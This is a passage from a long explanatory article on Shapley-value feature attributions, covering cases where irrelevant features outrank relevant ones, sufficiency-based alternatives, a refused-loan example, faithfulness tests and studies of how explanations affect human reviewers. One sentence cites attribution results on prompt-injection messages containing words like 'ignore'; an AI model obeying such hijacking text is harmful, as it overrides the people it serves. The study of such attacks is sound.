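| An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scored zero | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature had a nonzero score while a relevant one scored zero | 4.0% |

These percentages overstate the problem, because a function is counted even if only one of its 16 cases is bad. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 105,000 of the roughly one million cases, or 10%. The first row matters least, because a small score for an irrelevant feature does little harm if the feature still ranks last. The most serious failure, in which every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one, occurred in more than 1,500 cases.

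They also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 31% of the 3,200 cases overall, and in 3% to 59% of cases depending on the dataset. On one dataset, irrelevant features made up most of the top three in 26% of cases. But no relevant feature scored zero in any of these trees, so zeros like the one in the fee example may be rare even if wrong orderings are common.

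It is unclear how far these rates carry over to a bank's model. The calculations treat every combination of feature values as equally likely, which is never true of real records, and ten yes/no features leave out most of what such a model would use.

### Regression and continuous models

A yes/no output must be converted to 0 or 1 before it can be averaged, so a critic could blame the misleading Shapley rankings on that conversion. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) answer this objection in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* with models whose inputs and outputs are ordinary numbers.

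In one example, both features range from −0.5 to 1.5. The output equals x1 if x1 is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it equals x2 − 2 if x2 is below 0.5 and x2 + 1 if not. For the case (1,1), the coalition values are 0.5 for no features, 1 for x1 alone, 1.5 for x2 alone and 1 for both, so x1 gets a score of 0 and x2 gets 0.5.

That model's output jumps as x1 crosses 0.5, but many real models change smoothly. The researchers therefore add a continuous model, whose output is x1 plus a term that is zero when x1 is 1. Its output never changes faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. This property, called Lipschitz continuity, is valued because it prevents small input changes from causing wild swings in the output. At (1,1), x1 again scores zero and x2 does not. Their 2024 paper argues that the same failure occurs in models that are differentiable any number of times.

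Numerical outputs also need a tolerance, because almost any change moves the output a little. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount, and that amount can affect which features are relevant. They designed these models by hand to prove that the failure is possible, so the models don't show how often it occurs in practice.

### A score built on sufficiency

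Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. Their replacement value function gives a set of features the value 1 if the set is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the fee example, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. With this function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

To see what these "corrected" scores measure in the loan model, suppose that the bank refuses any score below −1 and that each feature can range from −2 to 2. The refused woman scored −8.5, so she needed 7.5 more points. The best possible income would have added 9 points, the best debt or repayment history 7 each, the best postcode 4 and the best age 1.5. Changing income alone could have reversed the refusal, as could changing debt or repayment history together with any other feature. Changing only postcode and age would not have been enough.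 All five features are therefore relevant.

| Feature | Shapley value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −4 | 0.43 |
| Debt | −3 | 0.18 |
| Repayment history | +1 | 0.18 |
| Postcode | −2 | 0.10 |
| Age | −0.5 | 0.10 |

Repayment history ranks equally with debt, even though it counted in her favour, because it had just as much room to improve. This ranking makes sense if she wants to know what could have changed the refusal, but it is odd if she wants to know what counted against her.

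Létoffé and colleagues compared the two scores on 11 datasets, using rank-biased overlap on the top five features. The average overlap between the corrected ranking and SHAP's ranking by absolute size was below 0.35 on six of the datasets. It ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a dataset with only four features. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated and that the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP need reassessing.

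The two scores measure different things, so low overlap is expected and can't show which is better. The corrected scores were also approximate. For a complex model, the software checks whether a set of features is sufficient only against a sample of the model's outputs, so some insufficient sets will pass because the sample lacks a counterexample.

### The reply that Shapley values answer another question

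A defender of SHAP can accept all of these calculations, because Shapley scores are not defined to identify the features that guarantee an output. Kumar and colleagues read them as explaining why a model gave this output rather than the average one. In the fee example, the scores divide up the 0.5 by which this customer's fee falls below the average. Adding the flat fee lowers the expected fee in one order and raises it equally in the other, so its score is zero.

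The examples don't break the Shapley conditions either. Huang and Marques-Silva quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. That doesn't imply that a feature with a contribution of 0 has no influence. And x2, which "should" have scored zero, does influence the fee of every customer without the flat fee.

I would call this reply correct as a defence of the mathematics and much weaker as a defence of how people use the rankings.

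 Someone who sees a zero beside a feature will naturally take it to mean that the feature did not matter.

### Which question an overseer needs answered

An overseer deciding whether a refusal may stand usually needs to know what would have changed it. Suppose the bank's policy forbids using an applicant's address, and the woman's postcode has a Shapley value of −2. Her income, debt and repayment history form a sufficient set. Even with the best possible postcode and age she would have scored −3, so the model would have refused her at any address. The refusal can therefore stand on permitted grounds, though an overseer who looked only at the Shapley value might overturn it. The bank still has a model that breaks its policy.

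If the bank used the same score to set an interest rate, each point would cost the applicant money, and the overseer would want to know how many points came from the postcode. The Shapley value gives that number. Shapley values are also useful for explaining why an applicant scored far below average, or for monitoring which features push thousands of scores up or down. In general, they are suited to explaining amounts rather than yes/no decisions, where sufficiency works better.

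Sufficiency also has a weakness, because it treats all possible values alike, however unlikely they are. Under this test, a feature can count as relevant only because of one combination of values that no applicant has ever had.

### Mathematical side effects

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues argued more broadly against Shapley rankings, on the grounds that the mathematics has unwanted side effects and the scores do not match what people want from an explanation.

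Adding a duplicate feature can also change the scores of the others. Suppose a model approves an applicant only if she has a good repayment history and a good postcode. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. For an approved applicant, each feature scores 0.375. Now the bank adds a "district" field that always matches the postcode. Under the conditional rule, repayment history rises to 0.417, while postcode and district get 0.167 each. The model makes the same decision about everyone, but repayment history now ranks well above postcode instead of tying with it.

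In this example, when the district is counted as a separate feature even though it duplicates the postcode, the postcode's score falls by more than half, and even the two together score less than repayment history. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different results, depending on whether the auditors counted the duplicate.

The marginal rule avoids this, but it relies on impossible inputs, which are hard to prevent when one feature is calculated from others. Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third feature is the product of the other two. Bank models often contain similar features, such as the debt-to-income ratio. Replacing the ratio while keeping the debt and income produces an applicant whose figures contradict each other.

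A third side effect appears under both rules. If a model multiplies its features together, and they are independent with an average of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For example, if two features have the values 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each scores 0.5. But adding 1 to the larger feature raises the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the smaller one raises it by 10. The equal split is fair, since neither feature contributes anything without the other, but it doesn't show which change would matter more.

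Kumar and colleagues trace this to additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called "mathematically convenient" and less harmless than the other conditions. Without it, one could give the same score to every feature that affects the output. Equal scores would be useless for an additive model such as the loan model, where Shapley values do well, but Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features.

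### What people expect of an explanation

The critique also draws on people's habit of explaining by contrast. Each marginal contribution is a contrast between the output with a feature and the output without it. The Shapley value averages all these contrasts, whereas people treat some as more informative than others.

Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle's wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, which was necessary, rather than by either mutation, since the other would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with dividing credit among all three causes, as Shapley values do.

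The conflict is smaller for rankings than for scores. If each condition is independent and holds half the time, a beetle with all three gets a Shapley value of about 0.46 for temperature and 0.08 for each mutation. Temperature comes first by a wide margin, as people would want, but people would leave the mutations out.

Finally, Kumar and colleagues doubt that Shapley values directly answer the questions of people who check models. A data scientist may want to know whether the data contain an error, whether the model relies on a spurious pattern, whether it is biased, or whether dropping a feature would improve its accuracy. Shapley values can prompt an investigation into any of these. This objection seems the most durable part of the critique because it doesn't depend on the choice of value function.

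### Useful to the model but uninformative

When people list important features, they usually mean ones that predict the outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. But a model can also improve its predictions with a feature that doesn't predict the outcome on its own, which statisticians call a suppressor. For example, if bonuses raise recorded incomes in December, a model can use the month of application to correct the income figure, even though the month doesn't predict repayment. A faithful attribution would credit the month, but a loan officer wouldn't list it.

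Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a model on it. SHAP still gave age some importance, while their own method, which scores features by how well they predict the model's output, gave it almost none. They regard SHAP's result as an error that could lead scientists to a false hypothesis about diabetes. The result would be wrong as a claim about the disease, but the model may have used age to adjust other measurements, in which case SHAP described the model correctly.

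### Salience in images

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions follow whatever stands out in an image. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs, some with a translucent watermark. The table gives each network's AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Training photographs with a watermark | AUC on photographs with the same mix | AUC when half of each class has a watermark |
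|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 50% of dogs, 50% of cats | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The networks in the first row had learned a shortcut, a clue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. Those in the second row were trained on just as many watermarks, but in their training data a watermark did not indicate a dog.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. For all three kinds of network, the ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it. For Gradient SHAP, the presence of the watermark explained 63% of the variation in this ratio. The difference in training between the first two kinds of network explained 2%.

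The 2% figure is the most damaging result, because the two kinds of network should have quite different attributions. One lost much of its accuracy when the watermark stopped being a clue, and the other lost none.

Clark and colleagues found the highest ratios in networks trained without watermarks, but these ratios are easier to defend. The networks' AUC fell when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks did affect their outputs, and crediting them may have been partly faithful. Networks trained on evenly spread watermarks may also have used them, as suppressors, to recover the picture underneath.

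In a further test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks. The pictures held the same information and the networks performed about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP gave the area with the bright watermark less importance than the same area without the watermark. The scores apparently depended on the size of the numbers that encoded each pixel. A baseline of zeros could produce this effect, since pixels close to the baseline tend to get little importance.

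A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with whole images made lighter or darker. Four of the five methods, including Gradient SHAP, gave lightness more importance in brighter images, regardless of how the network was trained.

Clark and colleagues tested one common type of image network, with the attribution software on its default settings. Their results provide little evidence about tables, where features have no edges or brightness. Exact Shapley values for the same networks might also have behaved differently from Gradient SHAP. They accept that salience is not the only influence, because training made some difference.

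### "Highlighted, therefore a learned shortcut"

The experiments were a response to a well-known 2019 finding in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in images classified by a network that recognised horses. The watermark was much more common on one class of image, and researchers took the case as proof that attributions can reveal shortcuts.

Clark and colleagues' results undermine that inference. Suppose one network in ten has learned a watermark shortcut, and the attribution highlights the watermark for 95% of those networks and 90% of the others. Seeing it highlighted raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to only 10.5%. In the horse case, the evidence for a shortcut was the uneven spread of watermarks in the data, and the highlighting only drew attention to it.

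Salience could also inflate the agreement between attributions and people. Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from surrounding tissue. A doctor marks them because they indicate disease, but an attribution may highlight them because they are conspicuous. Clark and colleagues therefore want researchers to re-examine earlier successes and design tests in which the informative parts of an image blend into the background.

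Readers also can't safely infer that a feature missing from the explanation played no part in the decision. Rawal and colleagues confirmed that developers can build a model that relies on a sensitive feature while its explanation shows a harmless one.

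## Finding out why the rankings differ

An overseer who has an officer's ranking and a Shapley ranking for the same decision can draw a wrong conclusion whether or not the two agree:

| Do the rankings agree? | Is the attribution faithful? | What the overseer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The decision is right, although the officer and the model may share a mistake |
| Yes | No | The model used the features that both lists put first |
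| No | Yes | The attribution is wrong, although the officer may have answered a different question |
| No | No | The model relied on an improper feature that it hardly used |

The case in the second row is the most dangerous, because nobody has a reason to look further when two plausible lists match. It can happen even when the attribution scores are exact. Suppose another bank's model reads only the postcode and outputs it as the score. Income and postcode both follow bell-shaped distributions, with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant with a postcode of -1 and an income of -2 gets a score of -1.

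Under the conditional rule, her income alone predicts a score of 0.8 × -2 = -1.6. Income adds -1.6 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is -0.8. The postcode adds -1 if it joins first and +0.6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is -0.2. A loan officer who sees such a low income will probably list income first too, even though the model doesn't use it.

An overseer can make the same mistake when the lists differ. If the officer names debt and the attribution shows income, but the model used the postcode, an overseer trying to decide which list is right will never consider the postcode.

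### A diagnostic procedure

These steps run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Step | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that both sides answered the same question | Whether there is a disagreement to explain | Whether either ranking is right |
| 2. Recompute with another value function and other background data | Whether the order depends on the analyst's choices | Whether an order that stays the same is right |
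| 3. Repeat the calculation | Whether sampling error could reverse the order | Any error that is the same on every run |
| 4. Change the disputed feature and watch the output | Whether the model responds to it in this case | Whether it would respond if other features changed too |
| 5. Fix a few features and vary the rest | Whether those features were enough for the decision | How much each of them contributed |
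| 6. Retrain without the feature | Whether a new model can do as well without it | What the original model did |

### The procedure on the refused loan

The second loan officer put repayment history first for the woman the bank refused, while her Shapley values put it fourth.

The bank should first ask him what he meant. His list matched the model's global order much better than it matched the Shapley order for this woman, so he was probably describing lending in general. The bank can ask him instead how far her history moved her score from the average. If he says "not far, because her history is ordinary", that resolves the disagreement.

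Recomputing gives the same order under the marginal and conditional rules, but using approved applicants as the background data moves repayment history up to third. For the model that reads only the postcode, switching to the marginal rule would expose the error by giving the postcode -1 and income 0.

The analyst should choose a second value function that differs substantially from the first. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured rank correlations between their eight Shapley variants and found that the variants fall into families. Two variants from the same family would probably agree anyway. Even agreement between families proves little, since both rules gave the flat fee a score of zero.

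To measure sampling error, the bank can keep the model and the applicant fixed and draw new background rows and new feature sets. Changing only one of these at a time shows which causes the error. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compares KernelSHAP's word rankings on ten texts as the number of feature sets increases. For questions with several possible answers, the ranking from 128 sets had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from 1,024 sets, and the ranking from 512 sets had a correlation of 0.84. Because the ranking from 1,024 sets is itself an estimate, these figures show how much the rankings were still changing but don't measure their error.

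Changing a feature and rerunning the model tests the model directly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a strong reason to do this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that, for fairly flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Running the model repeatedly can do better once someone has defined exactly what they want to know.

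The analyst still has to choose which change to make. Here are the results of two reasonable choices for the woman, whose score is -8.5:

| Feature | Score after improving it by one unit | Score after resetting it to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income | -6.0 | -4.5 |
| Debt | -6.5 | -5.5 |
| Postcode | -7.5 | -6.5 |
| Repayment history | -4.5 | -9.5 |
| Age | -8.0 | -8.0 |

Raising her repayment history by one unit adds 4 points, more than the same step in any other feature. Resetting it to the average takes away 1 point, because hers is slightly better than average. The officer is right that the model responds most strongly to repayment history. The Shapley ranking is also correct, because it measures how much each feature separated her from the average applicant, and her repayment history did so only a little.

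The bank should watch the score as well as the decision. It refuses any score below -1, and all ten of these changes would leave the score below that, so someone who looked only at the decision might conclude that no feature mattered. Changing a single feature can also fail to show that it matters when another feature is enough to produce the same result, as when either of two past defaults is enough for a refusal.

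The fifth step supports the officer's ranking. His top three features form the sufficient set described earlier, so they were enough to fix the decision. The top three Shapley features (income, debt and postcode) were not, because they contribute -9 together and the best possible history and age would add 9, which would bring the score to 0 and lead to approval.

Whether some features are "enough" also depends on what happens to the others. In the loan example, the others can take any possible value. Delaunay's test on invented hospital triage notes instead deleted all but the top words, and the model was more confident in its answer with only KernelSHAP's top words than with the whole note. Those words were enough on their own, but the test did not rule out that other words could have changed the answer.

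Retraining is worth the effort if the bank wants to stop using a feature. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) describes the main method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes information from the training data, trains the model again and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new model is trained on the altered data, the loss doesn't come from unfamiliar inputs. But the new model may replace the missing feature with a related one. If the bank with the postcode model retrained it without postcodes, the new model could use income instead and lose only a little accuracy, even if the old model relied on the postcode.

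### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test extends the fourth step to a whole ranking. It changes the features to reference values one at a time, in ranked order, and records the output after each change. If the most influential features are ranked first, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts from the reference values and restores the real ones in the same order. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests for images in 2018, and the usual summary is the area under the output curve. For one photograph that a network recognised as an albatross, Hama and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.27, meaning that about 27% of the pixels had to be deleted before the network stopped recognising the bird.

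"Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models" adapts the deletion and insertion tests to models that output a number, where neither end of the curve has to be near zero. It measures the area between the curve and a straight line from the first output to the last. In an additive model, this area averages zero over random feature orders.

For the refused woman, the score should rise as quickly as possible as her values change. The analyst could replace them with those of the average applicant, or with those of an imaginary applicant who is one unit better than her on every feature. The table gives the area above the straight line, with one step per feature:

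| Reference | Shapley order | Officer's order | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 11.0 | -2.5 | 12.5 |
| One unit better on every feature | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The Shapley order wins by a wide margin with the first reference and loses by a wide margin with the second. The first result was expected, because Hama and colleagues show that in an additive model, ordering features by Shapley values computed from the same reference always gives the largest possible area. The Shapley order in the table falls slightly short of that because it ranks features by size and ignores their direction. The main objection to the tests is that they can share the attribution's assumption about what "absent" means, and so give it a high score just because the assumptions match.

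The objection is strongest for simple models. The guarantee extends to models such as logistic regression, but Hama and colleagues show that it fails when features interact in more general ways. They compared six methods on house-price and particle-physics data, and KernelSHAP did best overall. This is some evidence in its favor, because the models were neural networks and the result was not guaranteed.

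Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the choice of reference reverses the result for linear models in general. If the test replaces features with zeros, methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value give the best rankings. If it adds random noise instead, methods that use the weights alone do. The loan dispute is similar, since the officer's first choice follows the weights, while the Shapley order also depends on the feature values.

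They also scored more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs. The order of the methods on the deletion test changed greatly depending on how the researchers blanked out pixels. Insertion gave a more stable order, but for a bad reason. The test begins with an image containing only filler, and 80% of the score built up while the image was still unlike anything the network had been trained on. Methods that quickly made the image look normal again therefore did well with any filler.

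None of the existing fillers that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images familiar. This makes a fall in the output hard to interpret. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the fall may occur because an informative feature was lost or merely because the altered input is strange.

Some test results can therefore be predicted from how the attribution method works. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that Value Zeroing, which scores features by the effect of zeroing them, should in theory be unbeatable on a test that records the change in probability. The paper counts changes of answer instead, which may weaken this advantage. Among the Shapley variants that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared, the one with an all-zeros baseline did best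 on deletion, with an area under the curve of 0.11 against 0.19 for a baseline of averages (lower is better). If their test also removed features by setting them to zero, that result is weak evidence of which variant describes the model better.

Researchers can search for the ranking that scores best, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. Its evaluation alters the images in two ways because earlier work had found the score sensitive to how they are altered.

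Two tests can also disagree because they measure different things. Hama and colleagues describe a photograph whose classification depends on many pixels when the test compares it with a blurred version, but on only a few when the test compares it with an image altered to fool the network. Both results are correct. So the bank needs to choose a reference that fits its question before seeing which ranking performs better. It can compare the woman with the average applicant to explain why she scored so low, or with the slightly better applicant to find what would help her most.

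### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a model that relies on known features and check whether the attribution finds them. This avoids the dispute over references, because the researchers know the right answer before they run the method.

It is hard to ensure that a model uses the planted feature. A network that can already diagnose patients from their scans may ignore an added watermark even if the watermark always matches the diagnosis. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigns some of the labels so that the original features no longer predict them well, then adds a feature that does. A model can reach high accuracy only by using the added feature. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained pairs of models for which one feature was known to matter more to one model than to the other. Some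 popular methods credited features that mattered less.

Delaunay planted rules in the instructions instead of the training data. He studied language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models read a routine patient note and judged how urgently the patient needed care. The question included a rule, such as to answer "immediate" if the note contained the code word "velvet" or "cobalt". Without the rule, the models gave "immediate" a probability below 2%, so any jump had to come from the code words.

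He compared KernelSHAP with LIME and with a leave-one-out method, which deletes one word at a time. The table shows the share of code words that each method ranked at the top:

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two code words | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three code words | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two code words | 100% | 98% | 100% |
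| One code word, plus an inactive decoy | 96% | 100% | 100% |

When any one of several words in the note is enough to produce the model's prediction, leave-one-out misses them all, because removing one leaves the others in place. The one-at-a-time test failed on "1 OR 1" for the same reason. KernelSHAP also runs the model on the note with all of these words removed, so it detects that they matter.

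KernelSHAP's ranking does not show which rule the model followed. Two equally effective code words each get half the credit whether the model needs both or only one. An overseer has to remove "velvet" to find out whether doing so changes the answer. Delaunay recovered the rules by also scoring pairs of words. This worked best when he used the log odds instead of the probability, which barely changes when it is already close to 1.

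The table covers only cases in which the model obeyed the rule. This is the right choice, since nobody knows the correct attribution for a model that ignored its instructions, but it leaves out the harder cases. The smallest model obeyed only 34% of the time. A score of 100% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each row rests on 20 to 30 answers from four related models. A random ranking found none of the code words under three of these rules and 41% under another, which suggests that the answers in each row were far from independent.

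### Adding something that does not matter

The opposite test adds a feature that has no effect and checks that it gets no credit. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on language models that write or summarise Python code. Their method, FeatureSHAP, divides a prompt into meaningful parts, such as one requirement or one block of code. It estimates a Shapley value for each part by removing parts and measuring how much the model's output changes. The scores for a prompt add up to 1.

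They inserted either a nonsensical sentence (one was about zebras navigating caves by sonar) or part of an unrelated prompt from the same collection. They kept only the cases in which the addition did not change the model's output at all. This left 54 to 395 cases, depending on the model and task.

The added part had a median score of 0 in every combination, and its mean score was between 0.009 and 0.049, compared with 0.146 to 0.194 for random scores. FeatureSHAP is therefore better than random scoring at ignoring irrelevant text.

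A method can pass this test without measuring how the model behaves. Vitale and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to assign importance scores from the prompt and the output alone. It gave the unrelated parts mean scores of 0.014 to 0.031, about as low as FeatureSHAP's. It never ran the model it was describing, but it could notice that a sentence did not belong. A method that gave all the credit to one randomly chosen part of the original prompt would get a perfect score of 0. Vitale and colleagues accept that low scores for irrelevant features are necessary but not sufficient.

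The added sentence is "irrelevant" only in the sense that adding it to the full prompt made no difference to the output. The Shapley calculation also includes it in versions with most of the prompt missing, where it may affect the output, so a small nonzero score could be an accurate Shapley value. Similarly, in the fee example, being an existing customer made no difference to someone on the flat fee but still got all the credit.

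### How far known answers carry

Planted causes are few, strong and easy to separate from everything else, unlike most of what a trained model learns. Delaunay's other results show that this difference matters. On triage notes without a planted rule, about 48% of KernelSHAP's top words came from sentences describing the patient's serious symptoms, against 33% for a random ranking. Leave-one-out, which had missed many code words, reached 55%. In messages that tried to hijack a chatbot's instructions, only 9% of KernelSHAP's top words were telltale ones such as "ignore", compared with 33% for leave-one-out.

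KernelSHAP could still have been right despite these lower figures. Nobody planted a rule that made the models use the symptoms or the telltale words, so a model may have relied on something else. When it is not known what the model used, the comparison is again between an attribution and what a person considers important.

A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If a method misses a single code word that completely determines the answer, there is little reason to trust it on a loan model. Finding the code word meets only a minimum requirement, and the method may also highlight a planted feature in models that never learned to use it, as Gradient SHAP did with the watermarks on cats and dogs. To check for this, researchers need to run the same attribution on a model without the planted rule.

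A bank worried that its model relies on postcodes can test its attribution software on its own loan records. It could keep the real features, with their correlations, and replace the outcomes with ones that depend on the postcode in a known way. It could then train a copy of its model on these records and check whether the software, with its usual value function and background data, ranks the postcode first. It should repeat this with outcomes that do not depend on the postcode. If the postcode gets similar scores in both copies, its ranking for the real model is no evidence about whether that model uses it. If the postcode scores higher when the outcomes depend on it, the bank has reason to take a high postcode score seriously. The real model may use the postcode in some other way, though, so the bank still has to change the postcode in the woman's application and run that model again.

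## What Shapley explanations do to the people who review decisions

Suppose the bank's attribution software finds the planted postcode every time, and its ranking goes to a reviewer who has a few minutes to decide whether a refusal should stand. The ranking helps her if she catches more of the model's mistakes with it than without it, but does harm if it only makes her more confident in a decision she would have made anyway.

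### The fraud-review audit

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured how Shapley explanations affect reviewers by having 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases in total. The cases came from five datasets covering risky pregnancies, two kinds of credit, income and real card payments. For each case, the reviewer saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and a short sentence about each of those features. Reviewers chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

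The chart always looked the same, but the value function behind it had eight versions. In a ninth condition, reviewers saw no explanation. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, did not tell reviewers which version they were seeing, and adjusted for differences between cases and between reviewers.

The effects are odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no change from the condition without an explanation, while for clarity it means average clarity among the explanations.

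| How the version fills in absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Background rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data (joint marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Cases that match the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
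| An altered case with a different prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with a chosen kind of output (filtered) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy, and four of the eight estimates are below 1. But reviewers' confidence rose clearly with the conditional, counterfactual and average-value versions. If a reviewer felt strongly confident about 40% of her cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%.

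The audit is good evidence against a large improvement in accuracy but weak evidence against a small one. If the reviews were split equally, each of the nine conditions had about 415, and a comparison of that size would probably miss an improvement of five percentage points more than half the time.

The model's errors mattered far more to reviewers' accuracy than any explanation did. The further the model's score was from the truth, the less often reviewers were right (odds ratio 0.19). They may have followed the bad scores, or the cases the model gets wrong may also be hard for people. But reviewers were less confident when the model was uncertain.

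Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The evidence is indirect, because reviewers rated confidence in their own decisions, and someone can feel surer without following the score more often. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is still a bad sign for oversight, since a confident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or look at the file again.

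The five professionals were no more accurate than the other participants, but they are too few to say much about professionals in general. For each dataset, most participants reported no knowledge of the subject. Many did know machine learning and Shapley values, so inexperience with the method doesn't explain the rise in confidence.

Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The card payment data is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it, but the authors released the 3,735 review records. Feedzai would presumably prefer to find that explanations help its customers, so the affiliation is not a strong reason to doubt this result.

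### Quality metrics and reviewers' ratings

The audit also found that none of the standard measures of explanation quality it tested was associated with greater clarity or confidence among reviewers. These measures included the deletion and insertion tests, stability under small changes to the input, and sparsity, which is how much an explanation concentrates credit on a few features.

Reviewers found the all-zeros version, which had the best deletion score, the most confusing of the eight. They also found the filtered version confusing, which had the best insertion score and the highest sparsity. Across cases, confidence was lower when explanations were sparser, which contradicts the usual assumption that concentrated explanations are easier to understand.

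That finding doesn't show that reviewers prefer longer lists, because the chart had four bars in every version. An explanation that spread its credit over 20 features looked just as short as one that relied on four.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues advise developers to use such metrics for debugging, not to predict how people will respond. They recommend the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions for clarity, but warn against the conditional version because it inflates confidence. That leaves the marginal and joint-marginal versions, though a reviewer who calls a chart clear may still misread it.

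### Random scores as a placebo

Comparing people who see an explanation chart with people who see none can't show whether any benefit comes from the chart's content or merely from having a chart. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested this with a placebo, a chart of random importance scores that looked exactly like the real ones.

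The researchers recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw ten pairs of charts and picked which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both models on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

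| Source of the scores | 19 features | 19 features plus 8 more | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

SHAP did best overall. With the larger set of features, participants who saw SHAP explanations scored 69.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw random numbers scored 60.2%, so only about nine points of the gain can come from SHAP's explanations. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many participants picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions told them not to. That rule would have been right for six of the ten examples with the larger set of features and five of the ten with the smaller set.

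The study concludes that feature attributions gave marginal help. A nine-point gain is more than marginal, but it is based on only ten examples, which varied greatly in difficulty. With the smaller set, the gain over the placebo was about three points.

Even an exact explanation can leave people worse off if they draw the wrong conclusion from it. Ridge regression is a simple linear model, and its chart showed the model's own weights, so the explanation was exact. With the larger set of features, people who saw the chart did worse than people who saw random numbers.

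These participants were novices choosing between two models, which is a different task from reviewing a refused loan, but the same control can be used with loan officers. If the officers overturn bad refusals equally often with real SHAP values and with random ones, the content of the ranking isn't helping them.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how well people who build models read the charts. They observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company, then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Each participant used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and so needs no separate explanation method.

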